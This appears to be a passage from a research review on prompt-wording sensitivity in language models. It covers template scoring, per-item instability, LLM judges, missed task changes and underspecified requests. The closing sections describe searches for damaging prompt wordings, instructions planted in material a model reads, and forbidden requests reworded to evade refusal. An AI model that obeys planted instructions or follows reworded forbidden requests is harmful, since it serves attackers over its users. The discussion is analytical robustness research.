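But Hua and colleagues did not rescore FormatSpread's own experiment, and the explanation fits it less well. FormatSpread's prompts contain demonstrations in the same layout as the test item. These show the model that a bare label should come next, so it is unlikely to begin with "I have chosen". Nobody has shown how much of the 76-point gap came from the scoring, and an accuracy of 4.3% with a colon still looks like a fault in the model.

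### A stable average can include unstable answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues asked three students to mark the answers given under all twelve templates to 50 questions from each benchmark. The answers came from Gemma-2 on the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini on the others. The students' majority verdict was the same for all twelve templates on 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness".

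The same figure means that on 80 of the 300 questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, the twelve templates agreed on only 52% of questions. Marking errors are unlikely to explain the low agreement, because the students agreed closely with each other and with the judge there. On NarrativeQA, where the templates agreed on 66% of questions, the students often disagreed with each other, so marking errors may account for more of the variation.

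Requiring agreement across all twelve templates is a strict test, since one differing result is enough to fail it. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Their overall value of 0.81 implies that switching between two randomly chosen templates would change whether the answer is correct on at most about 9% of questions, or about 16% for GPQA. A user who rewords a request once will therefore usually get an equally correct answer, but not reliably enough to call the model invariant.

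These changes can disappear from an average, as in the earlier example of a model that scored 80% under each of two definitions. A smaller version shows the individual questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Wording B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 80% |

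The standard deviation between the two scores is zero, yet the wording decides the result for four of the ten questions.

Let g be the share of questions that the model goes from getting wrong to getting right when the wording changes, and l the share that it goes from getting right to getting wrong. The average changes by g − l, while the share of questions affected is g + l. In the example, both g and l are 20%, so the average stays the same even though 40% of the questions change. Per-item stability requires g + l to be small. Even if an LLM judge marks every answer correctly, a tester who looks only at averages will miss these changes.

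Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this point in *ProSA* a year before Hua and colleagues did. The ProSA sensitivity score is the difference in correctness between two wordings of a question, averaged over all pairs of wordings and all questions. The example above scores 0.4, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues regard anything below 0.1 as highly robust. By that standard, Hua and colleagues' combined sample just passes, but GPQA may not.

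Other researchers have since found stable averages alongside unstable answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. On a sample of MATH problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.2% both with the original questions and when the researchers used the most common verdict (correct or incorrect) across all wordings of each problem. Yet the verdict differed on 9.7% of the problems, so gains and losses of just under 5% each cancelled out. The scoring treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as identical, so the "Fifty years" problem doesn't explain these changes.

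The most striking result from Faghih and colleagues is less clear. The labels given to a small Qwen model's answers changed on 23.1% of questions in TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark, with no change in accuracy. But the grading had three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted), so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. Faghih and colleagues also reworded the questions themselves, whereas a task definition is separate from the question. Human annotators agreed that the paired questions meant exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, so a few of the paraphrases may have been faulty.

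*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but 8–23% of items received a different answer. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the wording and the example, which each wording's average score does not capture.

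### Repeated runs as a baseline

Many models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change between runs even when the wording of the instruction has no effect. Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of runs regardless of the wording. Two runs will differ in correctness with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Different results from a single run of each wording are therefore weak evidence that the wording matters. The tester needs to run each wording several times and check whether results differ more between wordings than between runs of the same wording.

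Hua and colleagues reduced this problem by making the models always choose the most probable next token, as did Faghih and colleagues. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* notes that even with this setting, commercial services can respond differently to identical prompts. Hua and colleagues ran each template only once, so some of the changes in GPT-4.1-mini's answers could be random. This objection is weaker for the GPQA result, because those answers came from Gemma-2, an open model that testers can run themselves.

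Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to changes in the prompt, including typos and added characters, in *Brittlebench*. They acknowledge that they ran each prompt only once, which makes their estimate an upper limit when outputs are partly random. How much of the variance is random depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, while random variation within a model explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained only 4% and random variation 34%, so running each prompt once would be especially misleading for that measure.

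A missing baseline can also lead researchers to blame the wrong cause. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show gender bias. Some of the changes after paraphrasing may themselves have come from random variation, and only repeated runs of the unedited questions can show how many.

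Some effects of wording persist when each question is run many times. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) compared polite prompts with commanding ones, running each GPQA question 100 times under each condition. It found significant differences on many individual questions, but they disappeared when averaged across questions. Testing many questions separately will produce some significant results by chance, so the number of real differences is uncertain. Still, with 100 runs per condition, a large difference on a single question is much harder to dismiss as random.

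The study of product recommendations also compared repeated runs with rewordings. Lists from two runs of the same prompt shared 50–61% of all the brands in either list, while lists from rewordings with the same intent shared only 29%. The reruns and rewordings used different sets of prompts, so the comparison is less exact, and the researchers work for a company. The gap is still large, but a different list is not necessarily worse, because a request for recommendations has many acceptable answers.

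### The judge also depends on wording

Replacing rules with an LLM judge moves part of the problem to another model. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, treat Hua and colleagues' work as a reason to ask how sensitive judges are to their own instructions. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, giving each judge two equivalent instructions and repeating the same instruction as a baseline. Their measure is:

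effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording

The average effect was negative on all four tasks. It was −18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, −5.7 when they decided whether a statement was true, and between −3 and −5 on the other two tasks, where they chose between two texts. After Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the first two effects clearly exceeded the two-point threshold they had set.

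How sensitive a judge appears to rewording depends on how consistent its ratings are when the instruction stays the same. In the coherence task, a Claude Haiku judge gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated word for word, and 79.2% when it was reworded. For one DeepSeek judge, the figures were 63.0% and 62.8%. The small difference does not show that the DeepSeek judge is robust, because its agreement was already too low for rewording to reduce it much. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results where agreement between repeated runs is below 90%.

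A much smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Under two equivalent instructions, GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same on seven. Each majority came from 20 runs, but ten questions are too few for a precise estimate.

These findings are only a limited objection to Hua and colleagues' results. Their judge had a reference answer and only needed to decide whether another answer matched it, which is much easier than rating coherence. It also agreed closely with the human markers, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. The objection matters more for open-ended tasks that have no reference answer and no good scoring rule. Some tasks can be scored without a judge or an answer-extraction rule. *Does the way we write a theory change the program*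 (2026) had models turn written theories into programs and scored the programs by running them on fixed numerical inputs. The researchers accept that rigid answer extraction can inflate sensitivity, but they still expect word choice to have some effect of its own.

Hua and colleagues' case is strongest for average scores on question-answering benchmarks. Better scoring removed most of the variation between templates, and later work with other scoring methods also found mostly modest changes in the average. Hua and colleagues' own human marking contradicts the stronger claim that the template hardly affects whether an answer is correct. Sclar and colleagues' warning about relying on one prompt is still valid, although a large gap in scores does not by itself show that the model gave worse answers.

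A lenient judge can also miss real failures. Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations and consider only the final answer, which makes sense for measuring a model's knowledge. But the form of the output is often part of the task. If a user needs a single label for a program to read, and the model adds a paragraph under one wording, the program may fail even though the judge marks the answer correct.

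Most of the templates in this experiment also carry little information about the task. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, one of the twelve instructions is empty and another tells the model to "Put your analytical lens on". A model needs no instruction for this task because the question makes clear what to do. But when the input is a sentence to be corrected, translated or classified, the model needs the definition to know which of these the user wants. Low sensitivity on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles different definitions of an unfamiliar task.

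## The view that a model must also notice when the wording changes the task

A model can also have low sensitivity to wording because it ignores its instructions. Suppose a model translates every sentence into French, whatever the instructions ask for. Its output is identical under every paraphrase, so it satisfies the equation for invariance. If the task is translation into French, its answers are also correct. A tester who only rewords that task would find the model accurate and robust, but would not learn whether it uses the instructions.

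On this view, a model's output should stay the same when an instruction is merely reworded, but change when the new wording asks for something else. Requiring correct answers on every task under every wording already covers both, because a model that always translates into French would fail when someone wanted a grammar correction. But most tests of rewording hold the task fixed, so a good score on them is no evidence that a model changes its output when the task changes.

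### The two errors

Let A(I, x) be the set of acceptable answers to an input x under the instruction I. Oversensitivity is the error of changing the result when only the wording has changed, so that the model's answer under I is in A(I, x) but its answer under a paraphrase of I is not. A missed change is the error of keeping the same behaviour when a new instruction J asks for a different task, so that the model's answer to J is in A(I, x) but not in A(J, x).

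Suppose a user asks a model to summarise 100 reports in "at least 400 words" each, and every summary is about 700 words long. The user then tries two new wordings on the same reports. "No fewer than 400 words" is a paraphrase, but "around 450 words" is a different task, for which a tester might accept anything from 400 to 500 words.

| New wording | Summary stays at about 700 words | Summary length changes |
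|---|---|---|
| "No fewer than 400 words" (same task) | 98 correct | 2 too short: oversensitivity |
| "Around 450 words" (different task) | 90 too long: missed change | 10 correct |

The model gets 98% right after the paraphrase and 10% right after the change. Another model might misread "no fewer than" in 30 of 100 cases but get the length right in 95 of 100 when the user asks for around 450 words. It would score much lower on the paraphrases, at 70% against 98%, but it would follow the new instruction in 165 of the 200 cases, compared with 108 for the first model.

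The example can reveal a missed change only because a 700-word summary is wrong under the changed instruction. A model that always wrote 450 words would satisfy all three wordings even if it ignored the instructions. A tester who wants to detect missed changes has to pick a change that makes the old answer wrong.

### Excessive invariance in image recognition

The theory behind this view comes largely from research on images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, compare a classifier with an oracle o, in practice a person, that gives the true label of any image. They call a change Δx to an image x a nuisance if o(x + Δx) = o(x), and semantic if o(x + Δx) ≠ o(x). A classifier is too sensitive if a nuisance change alters its decision, and too invariant if a semantic change does not.

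Jacobsen and colleagues looked for excessive invariance by building a network that can run backwards, from its internal code to an image. They combined the part of one image's code that determines the label with the other part of a second image's code, then turned the result back into a picture. The new picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities, across 1,000 categories, as the first. A standard network showed the same fault under a different kind of attack. They attribute the fault to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest.

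Training a model not to react to harmless changes can make it miss meaningful ones. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers trained to ignore any change below a set limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. Because some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones, no limit prevents both errors. A classifier trained with a low limit can still react to large harmless changes, and raising the limit teaches it to ignore small changes that turn one thing into another.

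They demonstrated this on handwritten digits. One classifier came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at 87% or more under any change up to a certain size. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within that size to try to turn them into other digits, and a panel of people labelled the results. The classifier's label matched the panel's on only 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label, even where people now saw a different digit. On a set of automatically altered digits that people had relabelled, an ordinary classifier's labels matched theirs 51% of the time, while those of five hardened classifiers matched between 8% and 27% of the time.

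The argument about size applies fairly directly to instructions. Changing "at least 400 words" to "at most 400 words" replaces one word and reverses the requirement, while paraphrasing it as "no fewer than 400 words" changes more of the text. Counting changed words therefore cannot distinguish paraphrases from new tasks, and a model that learned to ignore every one-word edit would miss the reversal.

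A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could use it to label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. By the same reasoning, a perfect test of whether two instructions request the same task would require understanding instructions. This does not rule out a good but imperfect test, and people agree about most pairs of instructions.

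Experiments can test whether training language models for invariance causes them to miss changes. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An automated search either replaced words with synonyms, to make the model change a correct answer, or replaced one word with its antonym, to see if the model would keep an answer that was no longer correct. The table shows how often the search succeeded against BERT.

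| How they trained BERT | Synonyms changed the answer | Antonym did not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Synonyms and antonyms together | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on random synonym swaps greatly reduced oversensitivity but made missed changes somewhat more common. Missed changes rose more for RoBERTa, from 55.9% to 67.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that standard methods may reduce one error while increasing the other. In the third row, however, conventional adversarial training reduced oversensitivity by a smaller amount without increasing missed changes, which suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable. Their remedy, in the last row, teaches the model to represent synonym versions of a sentence as similar and antonym versions as different. It reduced both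 errors, but protected against synonyms much less well than the second method.

Each of these models had one fixed task, and the swaps changed the input rather than a task definition. Some antonym swaps leave the right answer unchanged, so the rates of missed changes are probably too high. The experiment shows that the trade-off can occur in language as well as images, but not that it occurs in instruction-tuned models.

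### Testing both errors together

Testers can measure both errors by using two kinds of edit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) built this idea into CheckList, a method for testing language software. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet whose sentiment the model is judging. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests compare the model's outputs before and after the edit, so testers don't need to know the correct answer.

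Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. When they changed a person's name in both questions, the verdict should have stayed the same, but BERT failed 11.8% of the time and RoBERTa 9.4%. When they changed names in only one of the questions, the two should no longer have been duplicates, but BERT failed 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%. Both models scored about 91% on the ordinary test set. The first test alone would have made them look fairly robust, and would not have shown that they often overlooked who a question was about.

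Later datasets use similar pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes ProbVAA, a collection of political statements, each with paraphrases and versions that have the opposite meaning. On this dataset, larger models handled rewording better than smaller ones but still had trouble, especially with the reversed statements. The same design works for task definitions if the tester keeps the input fixed and writes one paraphrase and one changed task for each definition.

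### Did early models read their definitions?

Gu and colleagues found that demonstrations largely made up for giving a model the definition of an unrelated task, one of several early signs that models were missing changes to their instructions. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompt templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates described the task properly, some were misleading and asked for something else, such as whether the text was about sport, and some contained an irrelevant remark.

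With no demonstrations, T0++ scored 78% on the original task when the template used the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. Webson and Pavlick describe instruction-tuned models as in some sense "too robust". More encouragingly, T0++, which had the most varied training of the models they tried, was the only one to score significantly better with proper instructions than with every type of bad one.

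They had assumed that people would do badly with bad instructions, but a follow-up experiment showed this was only half right. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar items to online workers. For the misleading instructions, they chose sentences for which the instructed task and the original task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model was doing. People nearly always did what the instruction asked. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the original task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, but inconsistently. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 answered the original question on all five items.

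Given irrelevant remarks, people and models behaved alike. The 2021 paper had called it "difficult to imagine" a person scoring 72% on the original task when the only prompt was a complaint about Middle English grammar. The workers scored 79% with that prompt, though on easier sentences. When a prompt contains no request, doing the obvious task is reasonable, and a tester should not count it as a missed change. The misleading instructions provide the real evidence, because they clearly specified a different task.

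Kung and Peng tested what models learn from task definitions during training. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model separately on three versions of the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. One version kept the original definitions, one had no definitions, and one reduced each definition to the list of permitted labels, or to nothing if the task had no fixed labels. The model trained on the reduced definitions did almost as well as the one trained on the originals.

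Kung and Peng also compared instruction tuning with random guessing. After training on one example per task, the model gave a permitted label 97% of the time, up from 27%, and its accuracy on classification tasks rose from about 13% to 43%. Choosing a permitted label at random scored 42.6%, so most of that early gain came from learning to answer in the right form. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which is harder to explain by format alone.

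All three versions came with two demonstrations, which could have supplied what the shortened definitions left out. Kung and Peng's later test of Alpaca suggests that models with broader training use definitions more. Alpaca's score on text-generation tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 without the definition, even though it still had one demonstration. Its score on classification tasks fell by only 3.4 points when the definition was cut to a list of labels.

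In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of a definition matter. They sorted the content of definitions in the same collection into eight types and retrained models with certain types missing. Information about labels mattered most. Without it, a 3-billion-parameter T5 model scored 55.3 on classification tasks, compared with 70.8 with full definitions and 55.6 with no definitions. Removing every description of the input lowered its overall score by only two points. In a separate experiment, a program deleted phrases from each definition as long as the model's performance did not drop. It removed about 60% of the text, and the model's score on new examples rose from 50.3 to 53.1.

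However, the model treated labels as more than format. When the label words had appeared in its training data, removing the list of labels made no difference, but removing the explanations of what they meant lowered its score by 13.2 points. A word such as "Yes" can mean something different in every task, and the model evidently used the explanations to determine which meaning applied.

It is reasonable to worry that a model that does equally well without a sentence may also fail to react when that sentence changes, but these experiments do not test this. The sentence may repeat what the demonstrations already show, and a model could ignore it when it is redundant but still follow it when it conflicts with them. To find out, a tester has to change the instruction and check whether the output changes accordingly.

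### Missed changes in newer models

In 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran such a test on five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. They gave each model the same input with an ordinary instruction and then with a changed one. The changed instructions asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their failure rate is

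P(the model still gives the ordinary answer | it got the ordinary task right)

This is the rate of missed changes among items the model is known to be able to do, so lack of ability cannot explain the misses. The table gives the rate as a percentage on one dataset per task, averaged over three phrasings of the changed instruction.

| Model size (parameters) | Incorrect option (science questions) | Opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Twice the answer (MultiArith arithmetic) |
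|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 92.1 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 36.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 20.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest models almost always carried on with the ordinary task, while the largest usually responded to the change. The arithmetic figures for the two smallest models are less reliable because each solved fewer than one in ten of the 180 problems, leaving very few items to count. The largest model's 17.7% is more reliable because it solved 97% of the problems. Its greater skill at arithmetic did not ensure that it would double the answer.

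One result shows both errors in a single model. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model missed the request for the opposite sentiment 57.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three phrasings. That spread is possible only if the model failed less than 10% of the time with one phrasing and more than 80% of the time with another. All three phrasings described the same changed task, so whether the model responded to the change depended on the wording.

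These rates may overstate the problem in normal use. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off the mode that lets the models reason before answering. For multiple choice and sentiment, they also used log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes no reply. The model therefore had to find the right answer and reverse it in a single step.

Results for larger models suggest that reasoning does help. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, with instructions that go against habits models learn in training, such as requests for deliberately wrong answers, code without comments, and advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 75.7%, followed closely by other OpenAI models, while Claude 4 Opus scored 67.2%. The largest Qwen3 model scored 54.2% in its reasoning version and 40.3% in the version without reasoning.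 However, the reasoning version did worse on one of the eight instruction types, question correction, where it scored 5.9% and the other version scored 34.8%.

On requests for deliberately incorrect answers, o3-mini scored 93.9% and DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from the same period, scored zero. All the models tested are more than a year old, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. Farajidizaji and Raina pair each question with an ordinary version, but *Inverse IFEval* does not, so some failures may come from questions that were too hard for the model under any instruction. *Inverse IFEval* compares its questions to an IQ test, which measures a general ability through problems that rarely come up in daily life.

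### The reply that people already check the paraphrases

Defenders of invariance tests can reply that careful researchers remove any rewording that changes the task, so nobody rewards a model for treating two different tasks alike. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) kept a rewritten question only if two language models separately judged that it preserved the original's meaning and constraints, read naturally, and differed substantially in wording. The researchers then read 50 of the rewrites they had kept and found no change of meaning. The human ratings of equivalence in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* served a similar purpose. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) introduces IFEval++, which automatically checks for invalid prompts.

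Some tests lack such checks. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) points out that PaRTE, which uses paraphrases written by a model, has no step to confirm that they keep their meaning. Where researchers do check, the reply is right about oversensitivity. Filtering makes the measurement fairer because the model does not lose marks for responding to a real change in meaning.

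But filtering out rewordings that change the task also removes every item on which a model would lose marks for ignoring the instruction. A well-checked set of paraphrases is therefore a better test of whether a model wrongly changes its answer when the task stays the same, but it can't test whether the model notices when the task changes. A benchmark with many different tasks would expose a model that ignores task definitions only if the inputs don't give the task away. Two sentences followed by a yes-or-no question look like a request to decide whether one follows from the other, and T0++ did well by treating them that way whatever the instruction asked. Researchers could easily test for this error by keeping some of the rewordings they now discard and scoring them against the changed task.

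### Requests with several readings

Both errors assume that an instruction has one meaning. "Shorten this report" could ask for a summary or for the same report with the padding cut, and two faithful paraphrases may favour different readings. A model that summarises in response to one and trims in response to the other has changed its behaviour, but neither answer is wrong. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard leaving such details unstated as a common feature of human language. It also reports that models respond in several ways, including hedging, refusing and asking for clarification.

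Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. For instance, a developer building a travel adviser may forget to tell the model to mention visas. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked how often the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met the unstated ones.

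In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, which are similar in many applications, and 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. How often the model met a requirement also varied more than twice as much between prompts when the prompt did not state it. One update to GPT-4o made its outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A user who relies on the model to guess a requirement can therefore lose that behavior by rewording an unrelated part of the prompt, or when the model is updated. These figures depend on which requirements count as essential, though, and Yang and colleagues kept any that at least one of three annotators considered important.

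Should the model guess, then, or ask? A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, L the cost of acting on the wrong one, and q the cost of interrupting the user with a question. Asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > q

Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to "shorten" meaning "summarise", and that answering a question takes the user half a minute. If a wrong guess wastes one minute, guessing wastes 0.2 minutes on average, so the model should guess. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, the average rises to two minutes, and the model should ask. This calculation assumes that the model's probability estimate is accurate and that someone is there to answer.

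Two companies have published rules that follow roughly this logic. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its literal wording. When the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, while stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. A model acting on a user's behalf should be more cautious about irreversible mistakes. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to attend to the user's unstated goals and standards. On long tasks without supervision, Claude should look for ways to ask a person a question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime.

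Both sets of rules leave the model to judge how unclear a request is. They describe intended behaviour, and Yang and colleagues' results show why it is hard to achieve. A model that always picks the reading it finds most likely may pick a different one after a small rewording. If the model states its assumption, a user who reads the answer can catch the mistake. When an application passes the output straight to another program, the developer has to specify the intended reading in the prompt. But listing every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the stated requirements could fall by 19% as the prompt listed more of them.

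## The view that tolerance should depend on who is speaking and why

The instructions considered so far come from people who are entitled to give them and want the task done. A deployed model also receives instructions worded by people who want it to fail, and instructions from people it has no reason to obey. On this view, no single standard of tolerance suits all of these instructions. A model should carry out an honest request even if it is clumsily worded, but it should not follow an instruction merely because it can work out the meaning.

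End users choose some wordings far more often than others. Many people write "summarise", some write "boil this down", and hardly anyone uses bureaucratic language. Adversarial wordings don't follow these frequencies, because someone searches for or designs them to suit a purpose. Gu and colleagues point out that adversarial edits are rare, which is a fair reason to leave them out of a study of ordinary users. But their rarity offers little reassurance about an opponent, who can reuse a harmful wording after finding it once.

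### Average error and maximum error

Let e(w) be the share of inputs that a model gets wrong when the wording w defines the task, and let p(w) be the share of users who choose that wording. What matters to users as a group is the expected error:

E = Σ p(w) × e(w), summed over the wordings people use

An opponent ignores p(w) and picks the most harmful wording within reach. If R is the set of wordings the opponent can reach, what matters is the maximum error:

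M = max e(w), over every w in R

Suppose a model gets 2% of inputs wrong under almost every wording, but gets every input wrong under one odd wording that appears in one request in 10,000. E is then about 2.01% and M is 100%. Fixing the odd wording would lower E by only about 0.01 percentage points, which no user would notice, but it would remove the opponent's best option. Halving the ordinary error rate to 1% would please users but leave M at 100%.

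Aiming only for a low M would also keep E low if the opponent can use any wording that users do, because M can't then be smaller than E. But M is much harder to measure. A random sample of real requests gives an estimate of E with a known margin of error, whereas a search for harmful wordings shows only that M is at least as high as the worst result found. Opponents also look for a new wording after a developer fixes one, while ordinary users go on writing much as before.

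A perfectly invariant model would have the same error rate on every paraphrase of a task, so E and M would be equal over those paraphrases. They differ only because real models are not perfectly invariant.

### Typing errors chosen for the damage they do

A well-known benchmark sets out to measure something like E with a method that measures M. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, tested nine language models with 4,788 altered prompts, many of them containing misspellings or synonyms. They first called the benchmark PromptBench, a name it shared with *PromptBench* (2023), a broader library of testing tools. They write that their purpose is not really to attack models but to simulate changes that occur naturally, since users mistype and choose different words. For a prompt P and a dataset of inputs x with correct answers y, however, they look for the change δ that achieves

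max Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y), over every δ in C

Here f is the model, [P + δ, x] is the altered prompt followed by the input, L is a penalty for wrong answers, and C is the set of permitted changes. The formula describes a search for the most damaging misspelling, which a user would rarely make. They call the results "adversarial prompts" whether they have users or attackers in mind, and acknowledge that this slightly misuses the term.

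Finding one such prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Zhu and colleagues also started from prompts that worked unusually well, because they wrote ten of each type and altered only the best three. Their figures therefore compare a very good prompt with its most harmful variant, a bigger gap than a user would see after mistyping an ordinary prompt.

Averaged over 13 datasets, models lost 31% and 33% of their original scores under the two methods that replaced words with similar ones, and 17% and 21% under the two that introduced misspellings. (The paper's introduction gives 39% for word replacement, which does not match these averages.) The models, all now old, differed widely. Over all types of change, Vicuna, an early open chat model, lost 69%, while the smallest model, Flan-T5-large, lost 13%. GPT-4 lost only 8%, but it was tested on prompts that the search had found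 for ChatGPT, because a search against GPT-4 itself would have been too expensive. The 8% is therefore not an estimate of the most GPT-4 could lose.

When Gu and colleagues replaced five to ten words at random in definitions without demonstrations, the average score in their six exact-match categories fell from 39.8 to 35.6. This loss of about 11% is a third of the loss from the searched replacements, but the models and tasks were different too. Flan-T5-large, which belongs to the same family as Gu and colleagues' model, lost little more than 11% even under searched changes. Only a test of both kinds of change on the same model could show how much of the damage comes from selecting the replacements by search.

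Searching for the most damaging wording also makes a test more vulnerable to faulty paraphrases. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 rewordings and ten of them accidentally change the task. Those ten can shift the average score by at most one percentage point. But the search will probably pick one of them, because a model that correctly follows a changed instruction will get nearly everything wrong on the original task. At least 85% of the people whom Zhu and colleagues consulted found the altered prompts acceptable. That would be more than enough agreement for a test that reports an average, but it is less reassuring for one that reports the worst result.

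Later work supports this concern. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for the misspellings and word replacements that most reduced the performance of Llama 3 and Flan-T5 on three classification tasks. Performance tended to drop more when the altered instruction differed more in meaning from the original, according to an automatic measure. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a change in the task itself.

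They then tested several remedies. The simplest was to show the model a few example repairs and have it repair the instruction before using it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the models lost, averaged over models and tasks.

| Remedy | Loss from misspellings | Loss from replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| The model repairs the instruction once | 1.6 | 13.0 |
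| The model, trained to make repairs, does so repeatedly | 3.0 | 7.2 |

The models repaired most of the damage from misspellings without further training, so they evidently could recover the intended words but had not done so while working on the task. Replaced words were harder to repair, perhaps because some replacements had destroyed part of the meaning. The trained version did much better on them, but Agrawal and colleagues took part of its training data from the same benchmark as their test instructions.

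### Three situations that share one name

Researchers use "adversarial" for situations that call for opposite responses.

| What the opponent does | What the model should do | Does invariance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a harmless-looking wording because it makes an honest task fail | Do the task as before | Yes |
| Plants an instruction in material the model reads | Leave the instruction unfollowed | No, because authority is what matters |
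| Puts a forbidden request in new words | Refuse as before | Yes, if the model refuses the plain version |

Suppose a company uses a model to compare bids and lets one of the bidders write the task definition. The bidder could try many fair-sounding definitions and submit one that makes the model misjudge a rival's bid. The model should still compare the bids correctly, just as it should if an honest colleague had written the same words. If the model were invariant to every paraphrase, including those chosen maliciously, the bidder would gain nothing by searching for a favorable wording.

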